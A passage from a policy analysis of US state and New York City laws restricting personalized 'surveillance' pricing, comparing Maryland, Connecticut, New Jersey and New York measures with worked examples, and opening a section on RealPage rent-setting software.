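The OECD experiment may have made notices look less useful than they are. Its participants shopped once, in an unfamiliar store, for small savings. With a 2 percent price difference, a person who bought a €50 item from the more expensive tab would have lost €1, which is little reason to read carefully. Real shoppers might see New York's required notice for months, read about it in the news, and look at it more closely when buying a $900 flight. The researchers also controlled the prices, so the study couldn't show whether a seller would change them in response to the notice.

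In other ways, the laboratory setting made comparing prices easier than it often is. Participants could reach the competing price for an equivalent item with one click, and they weren't distracted or rushed. Real shoppers may have to open another app, set up an account, and work out whether a different delivery fee cancels the saving. They also can't easily see what their neighbors would pay for the same item.

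With repetition, people may learn what the notice means, or they may stop seeing it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, recalls how companies made cookie consent difficult and frustrating for users, and fears the same will happen with the EU's planned controls on addictive apps. A price notice is less of a burden than a cookie banner because people don't have to click anything, but that also makes it easier to ignore.

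A more informative notice might do better. The FTC's proposed fuller disclosure, which would cover the data behind a price, is closer to what Porat's participants learned. InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* warns that it will be hard to describe so much data clearly at the point of sale without alarming people. The OECD's stronger notice added a clarification but still did not change what people bought, so more words alone are unlikely to be enough.

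Even a well-designed test needs a clear definition of success. The OECD's *Protecting digital consumers* notes that for many online disclosures it is unclear whether a consumer should buy, not buy or shop around, and that findings from one behavioral experiment may not apply to another question. For New York's notice, the most useful measures would be whether shoppers understand it and whether they pay less for the same goods.

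Sellers may already have the data to measure how the notice affects shoppers. A delivery company that shows the notice only to New Yorkers could compare their orders with those of customers just across the state line, before and after 10 November 2025. It could see whether New Yorkers abandoned more carts, checked more stores or switched off tracking. No company appears to have published such a comparison.

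## Bans on personalized pricing in Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey

New York's law lets a seller charge each shopper a different price if it posts a notice. Maryland restricted personalized pricing itself in April 2026, followed by Connecticut in June and New Jersey in July. Only Maryland's law is in force so far. All three laws exempt some discounts, and much of their practical effect depends on the wording of those exemptions.

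### Maryland

Governor Wes Moore approved the Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026) on 28 April, and it took effect on 1 October. *Maryland Enacts HB 895, Becoming First State to Restrict Personalized Pricing* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls it the first US law to restrict personalized pricing directly instead of only requiring disclosure.

The law covers shops of at least 15,000 square feet that sell food exempt from the state's sales tax, which is broadly the food people take home from a grocery store. It also covers services that deliver such food. The pricing ban applies only to the untaxed food, so a supermarket could still personalize the price of detergent.

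These sellers may not use personal data to set a higher price for one shopper or a group of shoppers. Maryland's definition of personal data is similar to New York's, and excludes public information and data stripped of identifying details. The statute calls the banned practice "dynamic pricing", although a price that rises for everyone with demand is still legal. An earlier draft targeted prices that changed within a business day, and another would have required other merchants to post a notice much like New York's. Lawmakers dropped both provisions.

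The statute doesn't define the baseline for judging whether a price is higher. In a supermarket, the shelf price is the obvious baseline, but a delivery app that shows each shopper her own price may not have an equivalent.

The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) lists nine exemptions. Some are uncontroversial, such as differences in shipping costs and corrections of pricing errors. Others are very broad. A seller may offer "a price" through a loyalty program that anyone can join, or to a consumer who agrees to provide personal data in exchange. Neither exemption requires the price to be lower than the usual one. Read literally, they would let an app ask shoppers to accept its data terms and then charge some of them more. A court might well reject that reading because it would leave little of the ban.

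A separate Maryland rule bars these sellers from using data about protected characteristics to deny a shopper an advantage that others get. It covers all their goods and services, not only food. New York's legislature dropped a similar restriction from the Act. Maryland's rule could create legal problems for ordinary senior discounts, because a store that gives 10 percent off to people over 65 uses age to withhold the discount from everyone else. The statute's nine exemptions apply only to the ban on higher prices, although the fiscal note describes them as applying to the whole bill.

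The attorney general's office enforces the law, and shoppers can't sue. The office must first notify the seller, which can avoid action by correcting the violation within 45 days. After that, the fine can reach $10,000 for each violation and $25,000 for each repeat violation. The office expected to need one more lawyer and a technologist, at about $325,000 a year, but the legislature's analysts weren't sure there would be enough complaints to justify the extra staff.

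### Connecticut

Connecticut's ban is section 11 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Various Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Proposals* (2026), also known as HB 5563 or Public Act 26-130. Most of the act covers other subjects. Governor Ned Lamont signed it on 4 June 2026, according to EPIC's *Connecticut Is Second State to Enact Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026). The ban takes effect on 1 July 2027.

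It replaced a weaker version from the same session. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *Bill Analysis* (2026) explains that the earlier text banned personalized pricing only for in-person sales. Online sellers could still use personal data to raise a price if they disclosed it.

The final ban applies to retailers of goods, online and in shops, and to outside services that deliver for food sellers or take their online orders. It covers stores of any size and goods other than groceries, such as shoes and televisions. A covered seller may not use personal data gathered through technology, such as cameras, sensors or device tracking, to set a customized price for a consumer or group, even if it bought the data from someone else.

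Connecticut's law allows price differences that reflect costs, timing, or supply and demand. It also allows a seller to offer a consumer a discount for purposes such as keeping her, winning her back or selling her something extra. The discounted price must be "verifiably lower" than a public price that the seller has advertised regularly for "a reasonably substantial period of time". In practice, the law mostly bans personalized prices above the advertised one. This is close to Maryland's rule but gives officials a definite price to compare with.

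Hotels, airlines and ride-hailing companies mainly sell services, so the ban generally doesn't apply to them. If they use personal data to raise a price online, they must display this sentence or a similar one:

"THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA".

Unlike New York's notice, Connecticut's states whether the shopper's data raised or lowered the price. The state measures increases and discounts against the regularly advertised price, and a seller that charges that price need not give notice. This method suits a hotel with a published room rate better than a ride-hailing app that calculates every fare separately. Few companies will want to print such a notice, so for some of them the rule may work much like a ban.

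Insurers are exempt, as are credit decisions based on certain data that federal law lets lenders consider. A violation counts as an unfair trade practice, which only the attorney general can pursue. Section 11 sets no fine of its own and doesn't give sellers time to correct a violation before the attorney general acts.

### New Jersey

Governor Mikie Sherrill signed New Jersey's law on 23 July 2026, as the State of New Jersey announced that day. The ban in the New Jersey Legislature's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026) begins on the first day of the thirteenth month after enactment, which is 1 August 2027.

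New Jersey's ban covers anyone who sells "groceries and other foodstuffs", whatever the size of the shop. That term includes paper products, cleaning supplies, beauty products and pet food, but not restaurant meals. Lawmakers first proposed a much broader ban, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act, Prohibiting 'Surveillance' Pricing for Groceries* (2026).

For groceries, New Jersey's ban is the strictest of the three. It forbids any pricing strategy that "determines or varies" their price based even partly on personal data. The ban covers price cuts as well as increases, and its definition of "price" expressly includes targeted discounts. This wording could even forbid a random price test like Instacart's if the software used account numbers to assign the prices.

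A grocer may still charge different shoppers different prices to reflect reasonable costs, but may not change such a price more than once in 24 hours. A discount based on personal data is legal only if it fits one of two exemptions:

- The seller publicly discloses who qualifies and offers the discount uniformly to a broad group, such as teachers or veterans.
- The discount belongs to a voluntary loyalty program that gives all members benefits under the same terms, explains the benefits and its data practices to them, and makes its terms public.

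The loyalty exemption expressly includes coupons based on a member's purchases. But a grocer that uses personal data for any of these permitted price differences needs the shopper's consent to use the same data for another purpose. Taken literally, this means a store that sends coupons based on purchase histories would need consent to use those histories to plan its stock.

The attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation and can recover actual damages if the seller was at least negligent. On 28 June, a committee removed a $50,000 minimum for those damages. The law firm Skadden (2026) says New Jersey is also the first state with such a ban to let consumers sue, including through class actions. That right comes from the state's older Consumer Fraud Act. The new statute makes a violation an unlawful practice under that act but doesn't spell out the right itself. The bill-tracking service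 BillTrack50 (2026) summarizes the act's penalties as up to $10,000 for a first offense and $20,000 for later ones, with triple damages for injured parties.

Class actions matter because each shopper's loss is small. A shopper who overpaid by $2 for coffee might recover $6, which is less than a lawyer would charge. If 100,000 shoppers each overpaid by $2, triple damages would come to $600,000. The shoppers would still have to show that they lost money, and an ordinary receipt doesn't show what anyone else paid.

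New Jersey also bars stores from installing new electronic shelf labels for one year, starting on 1 February 2027, while a state agency studies them. Stores may still repair or replace the labels they already have. Most electronic shelf labels show every shopper the same price, but the law's definition includes labels that reveal a price only after a shopper scans a code, and these could in principle show a personalized price. The statute does not limit the pause to labels that vary prices using personal data, although Tonsager (2026), in *New Jersey Enacts Ban on Surveillance Pricing*, describes it that way.

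### The three laws compared

| | Maryland | Connecticut | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Food shops of at least 15,000 square feet; food delivery services | Retailers of goods; delivery and ordering services for food sellers | Anyone selling groceries, except restaurants |
| Products | Untaxed food | Consumer goods generally | Food and many household products |
| What is banned | Using personal data to set a higher price | Customized prices, unless below the advertised price or otherwise exempt | Any price difference based on personal data, unless exempt |
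| Loyalty programs | Exempt if anyone can join | Exempt if members enroll and the seller posts the terms | Exempt if voluntary, with uniform public terms |
| Who can sue | Attorney general, after 45 days to correct | Attorney general | Attorney general and injured shoppers |
| Penalties | Up to $10,000, or $25,000 for repeats | Those of the unfair trade practices law | Up to $10,000, or $20,000 for later offenses; triple damages in private suits |
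| Effective date | 1 October 2026 | 1 July 2027 | 1 August 2027 |

### A coupon for shoppers who stopped visiting

Suppose a large supermarket sells a bag of coffee for $10. Its software searches customer accounts for people who haven't bought anything in 60 days and emails them a coupon for $2 off the coffee. Nobody else hears about the offer. In New York, the store could do this if it put the required notice beside the $8 price.

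Maryland allows the coupon because it lowers a price and the law exempts promotional offers. The exemption seems to apply even though a regular customer could object that she pays $10 only because the software detected that she still visits, so the store has used her data to charge her more. The exemption ends with the words "related to retention of existing customers", and a person who left two months ago may not be an existing customer. But those words probably limit only the last items in the list, and the store hasn't charged anyone more than the shelf price.

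Connecticut allows this coupon because its list of acceptable purposes includes "reengaging a lapsed customer". The store must be able to show that $10 is a real price that it has regularly advertised. It doesn't have to tell its other customers about the coupon. The duty to post a discount's terms online falls under a separate exemption for group discounts and loyalty programs.

New Jersey bans the secret coupon because the price depends on each shopper's purchase history and the store hasn't publicly disclosed who qualifies. The store could probably offer the same $2 off through a loyalty program if the public terms promised a coupon to every member who bought nothing for 60 days. It would have to argue that a coupon for buying nothing is "based on their purchases", but the exemption lists programs only as examples.

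A late amendment helps the store. Until 28 June, the bill required that all members receive "uniform pricing benefits", which could have meant the same coupon for everyone. The committee deleted "uniform" from that phrase and required uniform terms and conditions instead. Tonsager's summary still mentions uniform benefits, but the deletion suggests that members may receive different coupons under the same rules.

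Publishing the rule would also make the coupon less useful to the store, which wanted to give it only to customers who had really left. A regular customer who read the terms could shop elsewhere for 60 days and come back for the $2, much as some of Porat's participants turned down gift cards to bring the price down.

### When a discount is a surcharge

A supermarket could charge $8 for coffee and add $2 for its regular customers, or it could charge $10 and send everyone else a $2 coupon. Either way, regular customers pay $10 and the others pay $8. Maryland and Connecticut ban the surcharge but allow the coupon. A seller that wants to charge loyal or hurried shoppers more can therefore raise the public price and give discounts to the rest.

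The two methods differ slightly for shoppers. With the coupon, everyone can see that the coffee costs at most $10 and can compare that with the price at another store. A high public price may also drive away newcomers who have no coupon. The public price therefore gives shoppers some protection against a secret surcharge, particularly in a physical shop.

Customers have less protection in an app, where a seller can send personal coupons to nearly everyone and leave a few people paying the full price. Connecticut requires the full price to be generally available and regularly advertised, but doesn't require any particular share of customers to pay it. New Jersey excludes a discount if the seller set a fictitious full price to make the later reduction look real. Officials may find it hard to prove that purpose if some customers do pay the full price.

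Banning targeted discounts altogether would close this gap, but shoppers could lose offers they like. Say the coffee costs the store $6, and out of 100 shoppers, 80 regulars would pay $10 and 20 lapsed customers would pay no more than $8. With the coupon, the store makes $360. If the law forbids the coupon, the store makes $320 by keeping the price at $10, or $200 by charging everyone $8. It therefore keeps the price at $10, so the lapsed customers lose their discount and the regulars pay the same as before.

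With 30 regulars and 70 lapsed customers, the store would make $120 at $10 and $200 at $8 if it couldn't offer the coupon. It would therefore charge everyone $8, saving each regular $2. A strict ban helps regular customers when the store would earn more by lowering its public price to attract the other shoppers.

New Jersey compromises by allowing many targeted discounts but making sellers publish the rules for them. This seems better than exempting secret discounts, because shoppers can find out which discounts they are missing, and journalists or officials can check whether a store follows its own terms. The publication requirement will also end some offers that work only when regular customers don't know about them.

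### What consumer groups and retailers say

Supporters of the bans mostly talk about price increases. Announcing New Jersey's law, Sherrill criticized companies for secretly using families' data to charge them more than someone else for the same product. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, makes a broader argument in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026). He says shoppers used to benefit from being essentially anonymous when a seller set the price, and they lose that advantage when the seller evaluates them individually. His argument applies even to a shopper who gets a discount, since the seller has still estimated how small a discount it needs to offer her.

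EPIC's *NJ Governor Signs Grocery Surveillance Pricing Ban with Private Right of Action* (2026) adds that the practice gives shoppers worse discounts. This is plausible for regular customers, because a store has little reason to send a coupon to people it expects to buy anyway. It is less convincing for the lapsed customers in the coffee example, who get a discount only because the store knows they left.

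Damon King of the New Jersey Institute for Social Justice worries most about low-income shoppers, who are less able to afford a price increase. A seller trying to estimate how much each shopper is willing to pay may offer poorer shoppers lower prices, but it may also charge more to someone who has no car and can't easily reach another store.

Some of the sharpest criticism of the new laws comes from groups that wanted bans. EPIC called Connecticut's law a "great first step" and an improvement on Maryland's in scope and enforcement. Consumer Reports asked Connecticut's legislature to close the law's loopholes in the next session by tightening the discount exemptions, requiring sellers to disclose discounts and their terms, and letting consumers sue. It argued that businesses could otherwise profile people secretly, and that the attorney general has limited resources. The secret coffee coupon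 shows that the first concern is justified, and Maryland's plan for two extra staff gives some support to the second. Lawyers have also noticed the gaps. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Maryland Legislature Passes Personalized Pricing Ban, with Narrow Scope* (2026) describes Maryland's law as a study in the tension between consumer protection and practical regulation.

NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, opposed the state's bill, arguing that it could end some loyalty programs, coupons and customer-specific discounts. It blamed new limits on collecting consumer data, but the statute limits how sellers use data, and it expressly allows purchase-based coupons within loyalty programs. A stronger reason for the association's concern is that a grocer facing class actions and triple damages may drop a lawful program if it isn't sure that the terms are uniform enough.

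Business groups also warned that the restrictions could raise baseline prices, according to *Proposed NJ surveillance pricing ban gets mixed feedback* (Redmond, 2026). The coffee example, in which the public price stays the same or falls when the coupon disappears, leaves out rival stores. Coupons for lapsed customers often go to people who now shop elsewhere, which gives the other stores a reason to keep their own prices down. If no store could make such offers, competition might weaken and prices might rise. The size of this effect for groceries is unknown, and two months under Maryland's narrower law aren't enough to determine it.

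Consumer advocates warn in News From The States that violations of all three laws will be hard to detect. None of the laws requires a grocer to report how its software sets prices, so officials will depend on complaints, price comparisons like the Instacart study, and records they demand from companies.

### Possible legal challenges

No lawsuit against any of the three bans appears to be public as of 5 December 2026. The retailers' free-speech case against New York would be hard to repeat in Maryland, because Maryland's law limits what a seller may charge and doesn't require a notice beside the price.

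Connecticut's notice is easier to challenge. The Second Circuit's decision on New York's notice will also bind federal trial judges in Connecticut, but the two notices differ in ways that help each side. Connecticut's appears only when personal data has raised a price, so a hotel couldn't complain that the notice makes a discount look like an increase. However, "increased using your personal data" sounds more like an accusation than New York's wording does, and a hotel could argue that the state is making it criticize itself.

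Retailers could also argue that New Jersey restricts speech by limiting the data they use to decide who receives a coupon, and would probably cite *Sorrell*, the Supreme Court's decision on doctors' prescribing records. New Jersey could answer that its law regulates the price of groceries, and that stores can still advertise any discount they offer on public terms.

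## New York's move from disclosure to prohibition

As other states wrote bans, officials in New York began to want one too. By December 2026, the state legislature and the New York City Council had each passed a bill that would forbid much of the pricing the Act only requires sellers to disclose. Both bills covered most goods and services, not just groceries, but neither was in force.

### The attorney general asks for a ban

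Attorney General Letitia James called for a ban at a rally in Albany on 16 March 2026, about four months after the Act took effect. According to City & State's *State AG Letitia James pushes ban on surveillance pricing* (2026), she supported two bills. The One Fair Price Act, sponsored by State Senator Rachel May and Assembly Member Emérita Torres, would outlaw personalized pricing. A companion bill on physical shops would also ban electronic shelf labels, the small screens that replace paper price tags.

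James said that personalized pricing often makes people pay more for basics, and called it "exploitation". May argued that a price tag shows every shopper what she and everyone else will pay. If an algorithm sets each price from a person's behavior, she said, shoppers lose that information, and the seller may work out the most each of them would spend.

These objections are to the pricing itself. Neither official offered evidence that the notice had failed, and four months was hardly long enough to collect any. Given May's argument, though, New York's notice might not satisfy her because it leaves out what other people paid. Requiring sellers to show the standard price beside the personal one would have addressed part of her concern without a ban.

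Five weeks earlier, James's office had told the Second Circuit that the notice was a neutral statement of fact. The retailers say it expresses the government's opinion that pricing by algorithm is dangerous, and they can now quote the attorney general calling the practice exploitation. The quote probably doesn't help them much, because her dislike of the practice doesn't turn a factual notice into an opinion.

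Target, Marriott, Lyft and Instacart lobbied on the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Industry-Wide Surveillance Pricing Ban to Advance in NY Senate* (2026). The legislature passed it late on 4 June, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive* (2026).

### What the state bill would prohibit

The bill, published as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would rewrite section 349-a, which contains the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act. It would replace the required eleven-word notice with a ban.

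The change would take effect 180 days after the bill became law. If Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on her last possible day, 31 December 2026, the ban would begin on 29 June 2027. Sellers would have to keep posting the notice until then. After that, the retailers' appeal might become moot, since judges don't usually rule on a requirement that no longer exists.

Lawmakers removed a disclosure requirement for dynamic pricing from New York's bill banning personalized pricing before the final vote. An earlier draft, which the New York State Senate also publishes, would have required a seller that changed a price more than once in 24 hours to explain how often it did so and why. WSGR Data Advisor's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026) says that companies using dynamic pricing would still face a disclosure requirement, but that describes the earlier draft.

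The bill would ban "surveillance pricing", which means using an algorithm and personal data to give customers different prices for the same thing, even if the algorithm only partly determines the price. The ban would apply whether or not the price "fluctuates", which matters under the Act. This would settle one of the Act's harder questions, how to treat random price tests. Suppose a grocer uses account numbers to assign shoppers at random to a price of $4 or $5 for eggs. This would probably be illegal under the bill, because the grocer is using personal data to offer different prices, even if the account numbers reveal nothing about the shoppers. The grocer could still test prices store by store.

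The bill would also protect some people outside New York. Smalley describes a 2025 report by a San Francisco news outlet, whose reporter changed a browser's location and found that the same New York City hotel rooms cost more for customers in San Francisco than for those in Phoenix. The Act doesn't require a notice for the San Francisco customer because she isn't in New York, but the bill would cover her because she is buying something for use in the state. It would also cover anyone who buys from a company domiciled in New York, wherever the buyer is.

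The bill could also affect data brokers and suppliers of pricing software, because it forbids companies to collect, sell or share personal data to help someone personalize prices. A supplier acting for a seller would be liable only if it showed "reckless disregard" of the seller's illegal conduct.

Insurers would remain exempt, but banks would lose the broad exemption they have under the Act. They could still use personal data to judge whether a borrower is likely to repay a loan and to price the loan accordingly. This exception would not cover a bank that personalized an ordinary account fee for some other reason. The bill also exempts prices that federal or state law requires or expressly authorizes.

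Ride-hailing and delivery companies could use a customer's location to calculate the cost of a trip or to assess local supply and demand, if the customer had knowingly shared it. They could still charge everyone in a neighborhood a surge fare, but it would be illegal to charge a rider more because her phone was about to die. Smalley reports that the City Council has cited a whistleblower who said his ride-hailing company charged such riders more. This is one person's account of one company, so it isn't evidence that the practice is common.

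### Which discounts would survive

Much of the bill is about discounts. A seller could use personal data to reduce a price only in these cases:

- The shopper has joined a loyalty program that offers the discount to all its members in the local area under public terms. The program may have tiers based on past purchases.
- She has told the seller that she belongs to a broad group, such as veterans, teachers or seniors, or has given it her date of birth.
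- The seller relies only on her past purchases from that seller, doesn't combine them with other data about her, and discloses that it used them.
- She is shopping on an online marketplace, and the discount depends only on her past purchases from the merchant in question or is a one-time offer for the merchant's new customers.

The seller must offer the discount uniformly to everyone who meets the disclosed conditions. The discount must also be a real reduction from a "reference price" that the seller has openly offered to the public for a "reasonably substantial and recent period of time".

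The bill is harder to evade than the bans in Maryland and Connecticut because it limits the data sellers can use to decide who gets a discount. A seller that raised its public price and sent coupons to most shoppers couldn't use browsing history, income or location to choose who got them.

A supermarket could still use purchase history to send a $2 coffee coupon to people who haven't shopped for 60 days, if it disclosed the condition and its use of their records. Its regular customers would still pay $10. Torres has said that companies can't use personal data to find a shopper's "max price" and then call a lower price a discount. That claim is too broad, because a store could still use its own sales records, which may be its best guide to what a customer will pay.

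The supermarket would have to put its disclosure near the price, so shoppers would still see a notice beside some discounts. Unlike the Act's eleven-word notice, it would identify the data. It is less clear whether customers who don't qualify would hear about the offer. The earlier draft required sellers to disclose the conditions before offering a discount, but the final text refers only to conditions that are "disclosed", without specifying to whom.

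The requirement to treat eligible shoppers uniformly would also make discounts harder to test. A store that sent the coffee coupon to a random half of its lapsed customers would exclude others who met the same conditions.

### Enforcement and the abandoned shelf-label ban

The attorney general would enforce the ban. She would no longer have to send a warning letter first and could go to court on five days' notice. The court could fine a seller up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, and would order it to compensate shoppers where appropriate. Like the Act, the bill doesn't define what counts as one violation, but it would let the attorney general write regulations, which could clarify this.

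Removing the warning letter would matter in a case like Instacart's, because the bill would let James sue over violations that had already stopped.

Shoppers couldn't sue under the bill themselves. The bills James supported in March would have let them, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Algorithmic and Surveillance-Based Pricing in State AGs' Crosshairs* (2026). She called a private right of action "critical to all consumers" but said she would leave the matter to lawmakers, who removed it. They also dropped a penalty that might have been the more serious threat to a national retailer. If a seller's profits from breaking the law exceeded the fixed fines, the penalty would have equaled those profits.

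The companion bill on electronic shelf labels failed. The Senate approved it twice, the second time on 4 June, but the Assembly never voted on it. Its main supporter was the United Food and Commercial Workers International Union, which argues that stores can use the labels to raise prices instantly and employ fewer people. Stores say the labels are more convenient than changing paper tags by hand. Opponents of the bill compared paper tags to carrier pigeons on the digital screen of a truck parked outside the Capitol.

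The bill's failure made little difference to personalized pricing, because the One Fair Price Act applies in physical shops as well as online, whatever kind of label the shop uses. The Act does not limit how often a store may change its prices, so the union's other complaints remain unaddressed.

### The dispute before the governor

The Business Council of New York State opposes the bill, saying it would make targeted discounts illegal. In a flyer against the earlier draft, the Council (2026) describes a shopper who leaves an item in her online cart. A week later, the store emails her an extra 10 percent off if she completes the purchase. The Council argues that this would count as surveillance pricing because an algorithm uses her browsing data to offer a lower price to her alone.

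It is right about this discount, and James's office agrees. The office said in a memo to lawmakers that the bill would allow "just for you" coupons based on items a family often buys, but not a discount to persuade someone to buy what is already in her cart, Buffalo Toronto Public Media reports. The store could still cut the price for everyone and email her about the sale, since the bill lets sellers advertise general discounts to win back customers who haven't opted out. But a store willing to give one hesitant shopper 10 percent off may not want to give it to every customer.

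Mike Durant, who leads the Food Industry Alliance of New York State, said in June that its member grocers would stop offering loyalty programs if the bill became law as written. This seems exaggerated, because the bill expressly allows loyalty programs, including tiered ones. A cautious grocer might still worry that its offers were not "uniform" enough, since each repeat violation could cost it up to $20,000. Clear regulations from James would relieve much of that worry.

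Clark (2026), in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*, reports that the Business Council launched a six-figure campaign on 18 November against the state bill and a similar measure in New York City. The next day Alexis Richards, a spokeswoman for James's office, which helped write the state bill, said that voters had just delivered "a mandate for affordability" and that businesses with questions should ask the office instead of going to the press. This doesn't answer the Business Council's point, since a shopper who loses a 10 percent discount won't find the purchase more affordable. The office's June memo answered it better by naming discounts that would remain.

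Hochul can sign the bill, veto it, or sign it after negotiating a "chapter amendment". Under a chapter amendment, the governor approves a bill in exchange for lawmakers' agreement to pass changes to it the next year (Clark 2026, *Full list*). Hochul did this with at least five of the 61 bills she finished considering on 23 November. The legislature must pass the changes, although Smalley describes the process as a power to amend bills unilaterally.

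Both sides hope to use this process. The American Economic Liberties Project's *NY's Surveillance Pricing Bill Is a Step in the Right Direction* (2026) asks Hochul to restore the private right of action and to refuse businesses any further exemptions. Consumer Reports' *New York legislature passes key bill to curb personalized pricing* (2026) also asks her to let shoppers sue. But when she signed the FAIR Business Practices Act, another consumer-protection law that James had championed, she negotiated an amendment that limited when individuals could sue, City & State reports.

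According to Clark, Hochul was still deciding on 19 November whether to sign the One Fair Price Act. As of 5 December 2026, there appear to be no public reports that she has signed or vetoed it. She has until 31 December to act.

### New York City's ordinance

The city council passed its own ban on 12 November, by 44 votes to 5, without waiting for her. Council Speaker Julie Menin had introduced the bill, Introduction 891, on 14 May. *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026), on the bill-tracking site intro.nyc, summarizes the ordinance, which defines surveillance pricing in almost the same words as the state bill and applies to any business or service provider. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, reports that it covers sales online and in stores.

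Sellers could still offer "bona fide discounts". The council's examples are buy-one-get-one-free deals, loyalty programs, and discounts for veterans and students. The ordinance also exempts certain regulated activity.

Some business groups doubt that these exceptions go far enough. In its *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing*, the Partnership for New York City warned that under the version before the council in June, a local restaurant couldn't send a "we miss you" offer to people who had stopped coming. It also argued that the state bill made a city ban unnecessary. That argument is weaker while the bill remains unsigned, and would fail if Hochul vetoed it.

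The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) would enforce the ordinance, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Kim describes this as a fine for each transaction, which would make the total easier to calculate than under the Act. In its June testimony, DCWP asked the council to let shoppers sue as well, but the summary of the final bill mentions only enforcement by the department.

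DCWP, a city agency, may be a more active enforcer than the state has been. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran the FTC's consumer-protection bureau under Lina Khan, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The department can already act against "unconscionable" business practices, but only after a lengthy process to write a rule about each one. The ordinance would specifically ban personalized pricing, so the department could skip that step.

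The state bill doesn't say whether it would override local bans. The earlier draft would have let cities enforce the state's ban, but lawmakers removed that provision, so the city's own ordinance now matters more to DCWP. If the bill and the ordinance both became law, a seller might have to comply with both. A seller might also argue that the city can't ban pricing that the Act permits with a notice, but the Act only requires disclosure and doesn't give anyone a right to personalize prices.

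Introduction 891 was not yet law on 4 December, when intro.nyc listed it as awaiting the mayor's signature. Mamdani has praised the bill. Under the city's charter, it becomes law without his signature if he takes no action within 30 days, a period that ends around 12 December. EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing* implies in its title that the ban is already law, but its text urges the mayor to sign the bill. The published summary gives no effective date for the ban.

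Smalley reports that Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports expects the ordinance to matter beyond the city's eight million residents, because businesses that have to change their pricing for New York City may change it everywhere. That is more likely if running two pricing systems would be costly. An online shop that already adjusts its prices by location could change its pricing only for New Yorkers.

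When Menin introduced her bill, supporters expected New York to be the first American city with such a ban, according to the NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing*. But Seattle's ban was signed first, in October 2026. Smalley calls the two ordinances similar, though in early December only Seattle's had become law.

### A winter coat under the three measures

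Suppose a shopper in Queens looks at a winter coat on a store's website. The store has advertised it for $200 all season. The store's software could use her data in several ways, and the three measures treat them differently:

| What the store does | The Act | State bill | City ordinance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges her $220 because her browsing suggests she is keen to buy | Legal with the notice | Banned | Banned |
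| Offers her the coat for $180 because she left it in her cart | Legal with the notice | Banned | Probably banned |
| Offers $180 to everyone who bought boots from the store last winter, and discloses this | Legal with the notice | Allowed, if the store uses no other data about them | Probably allowed, at least through a loyalty program |
| Cuts the price to $180 for everyone | Legal without a notice | Allowed | Allowed |

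Only the Act applies today. If the store charges the shopper $220 and posts the required disclosure beside the price, she has no complaint under the Act. Either ban would prohibit the store from charging her the extra $20.

She would also lose the $180 offer for the coat in her cart under the bans. Under the Act, she could take it and save $20. Whether she gains from a ban therefore depends on how the store would have used her data and whether it would respond by holding a sale for everyone.

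The possible penalties also differ greatly. Say the store charges 50 New York City shoppers $220 each, and a court treats every sale as a violation. Under the Act, if the store left out the notice and then ignored James's letter, it could pay at most $50,000. If it added the notice by her deadline, it would pay nothing and could keep charging $220. The city's maximum would also be $50,000, but for charging that price, not for omitting the notice. The state bill could cost the store $5,000 for the first sale and $20,000 for each of the other 49, for a total of $985,000. The court could also make it return the $1,000 the shoppers had overpaid.

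Each shopper's share of that money would be $20, and few people would sue over that amount even if the bill let them. Once the notice is gone, a store that breaks the ban has no reason to tell shoppers it used their data, so James or DCWP would have to find the violation.

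## Rent-setting software in New York and Connecticut

Laws on personalized pricing don't stop landlords from overcharging tenants with the help of competitors. Rent-setting software uses apartment data, some of which may come from rival landlords, so New York treats it as a problem of antitrust law, which protects competition. The state's ban took effect on 15 December 2025, but a federal judge blocked part of it in September 2026.

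### How the software recommends a rent

RealPage, a Texas company, sells the best-known software of this kind. A landlord connects it to a building's records of which apartments are empty, when leases end and how many people want to rent. The software compares this supply and demand with rents at other buildings and recommends a rent for each floor plan, such as a one-bedroom, and for individual apartments. In its court brief against New York's law, RealPage (2025) says that landlords can adjust more than 100 settings to suit their own strategy, and that they reject the recommended rent "a significant percentage of the time".

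The main dispute is over data from other buildings. RealPage says its current software recommends rents using only public data about competitors, such as advertised rents. Earlier versions also used private data, which landlords agreed to give RealPage through two products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, according to a Justice Department court filing. In another filing, the department alleged that RealPage used this data to train its models and to recommend rents.

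Private records are more useful than advertisements. A landlord might advertise an apartment at $2,200 but sign the lease at $2,050 because the building is half empty. A rival who saw only the advertisement wouldn't know how far to cut his own rent to compete.

RealPage says no customer has ever been able to see another customer's data. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a landlord can benefit from a rival's records without seeing them if the software uses them to calculate the recommended rent.

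### How rents can rise without an agreement

Suppose two buildings, the Oak and the Elm, each have 100 similar apartments and compete for the same renters. Each can charge $2,000 or $2,200 a month, and its costs are the same either way. The Oak's revenue depends on both rents:

| Oak's rent | Elm's rent | Apartments the Oak fills | Oak's monthly revenue |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $2,000 | $2,000 | 95 | $190,000 |
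| $2,200 | $2,000 | 85 | $187,000 |
| $2,000 | $2,200 | 100 | $200,000 |
| $2,200 | $2,200 | 90 | $198,000 |

The Oak earns more that month at $2,000, whatever the Elm charges. The same is true for the Elm, so both charge $2,000. Each would earn $8,000 more if both charged $2,200, but neither owner can trust the other not to undercut.

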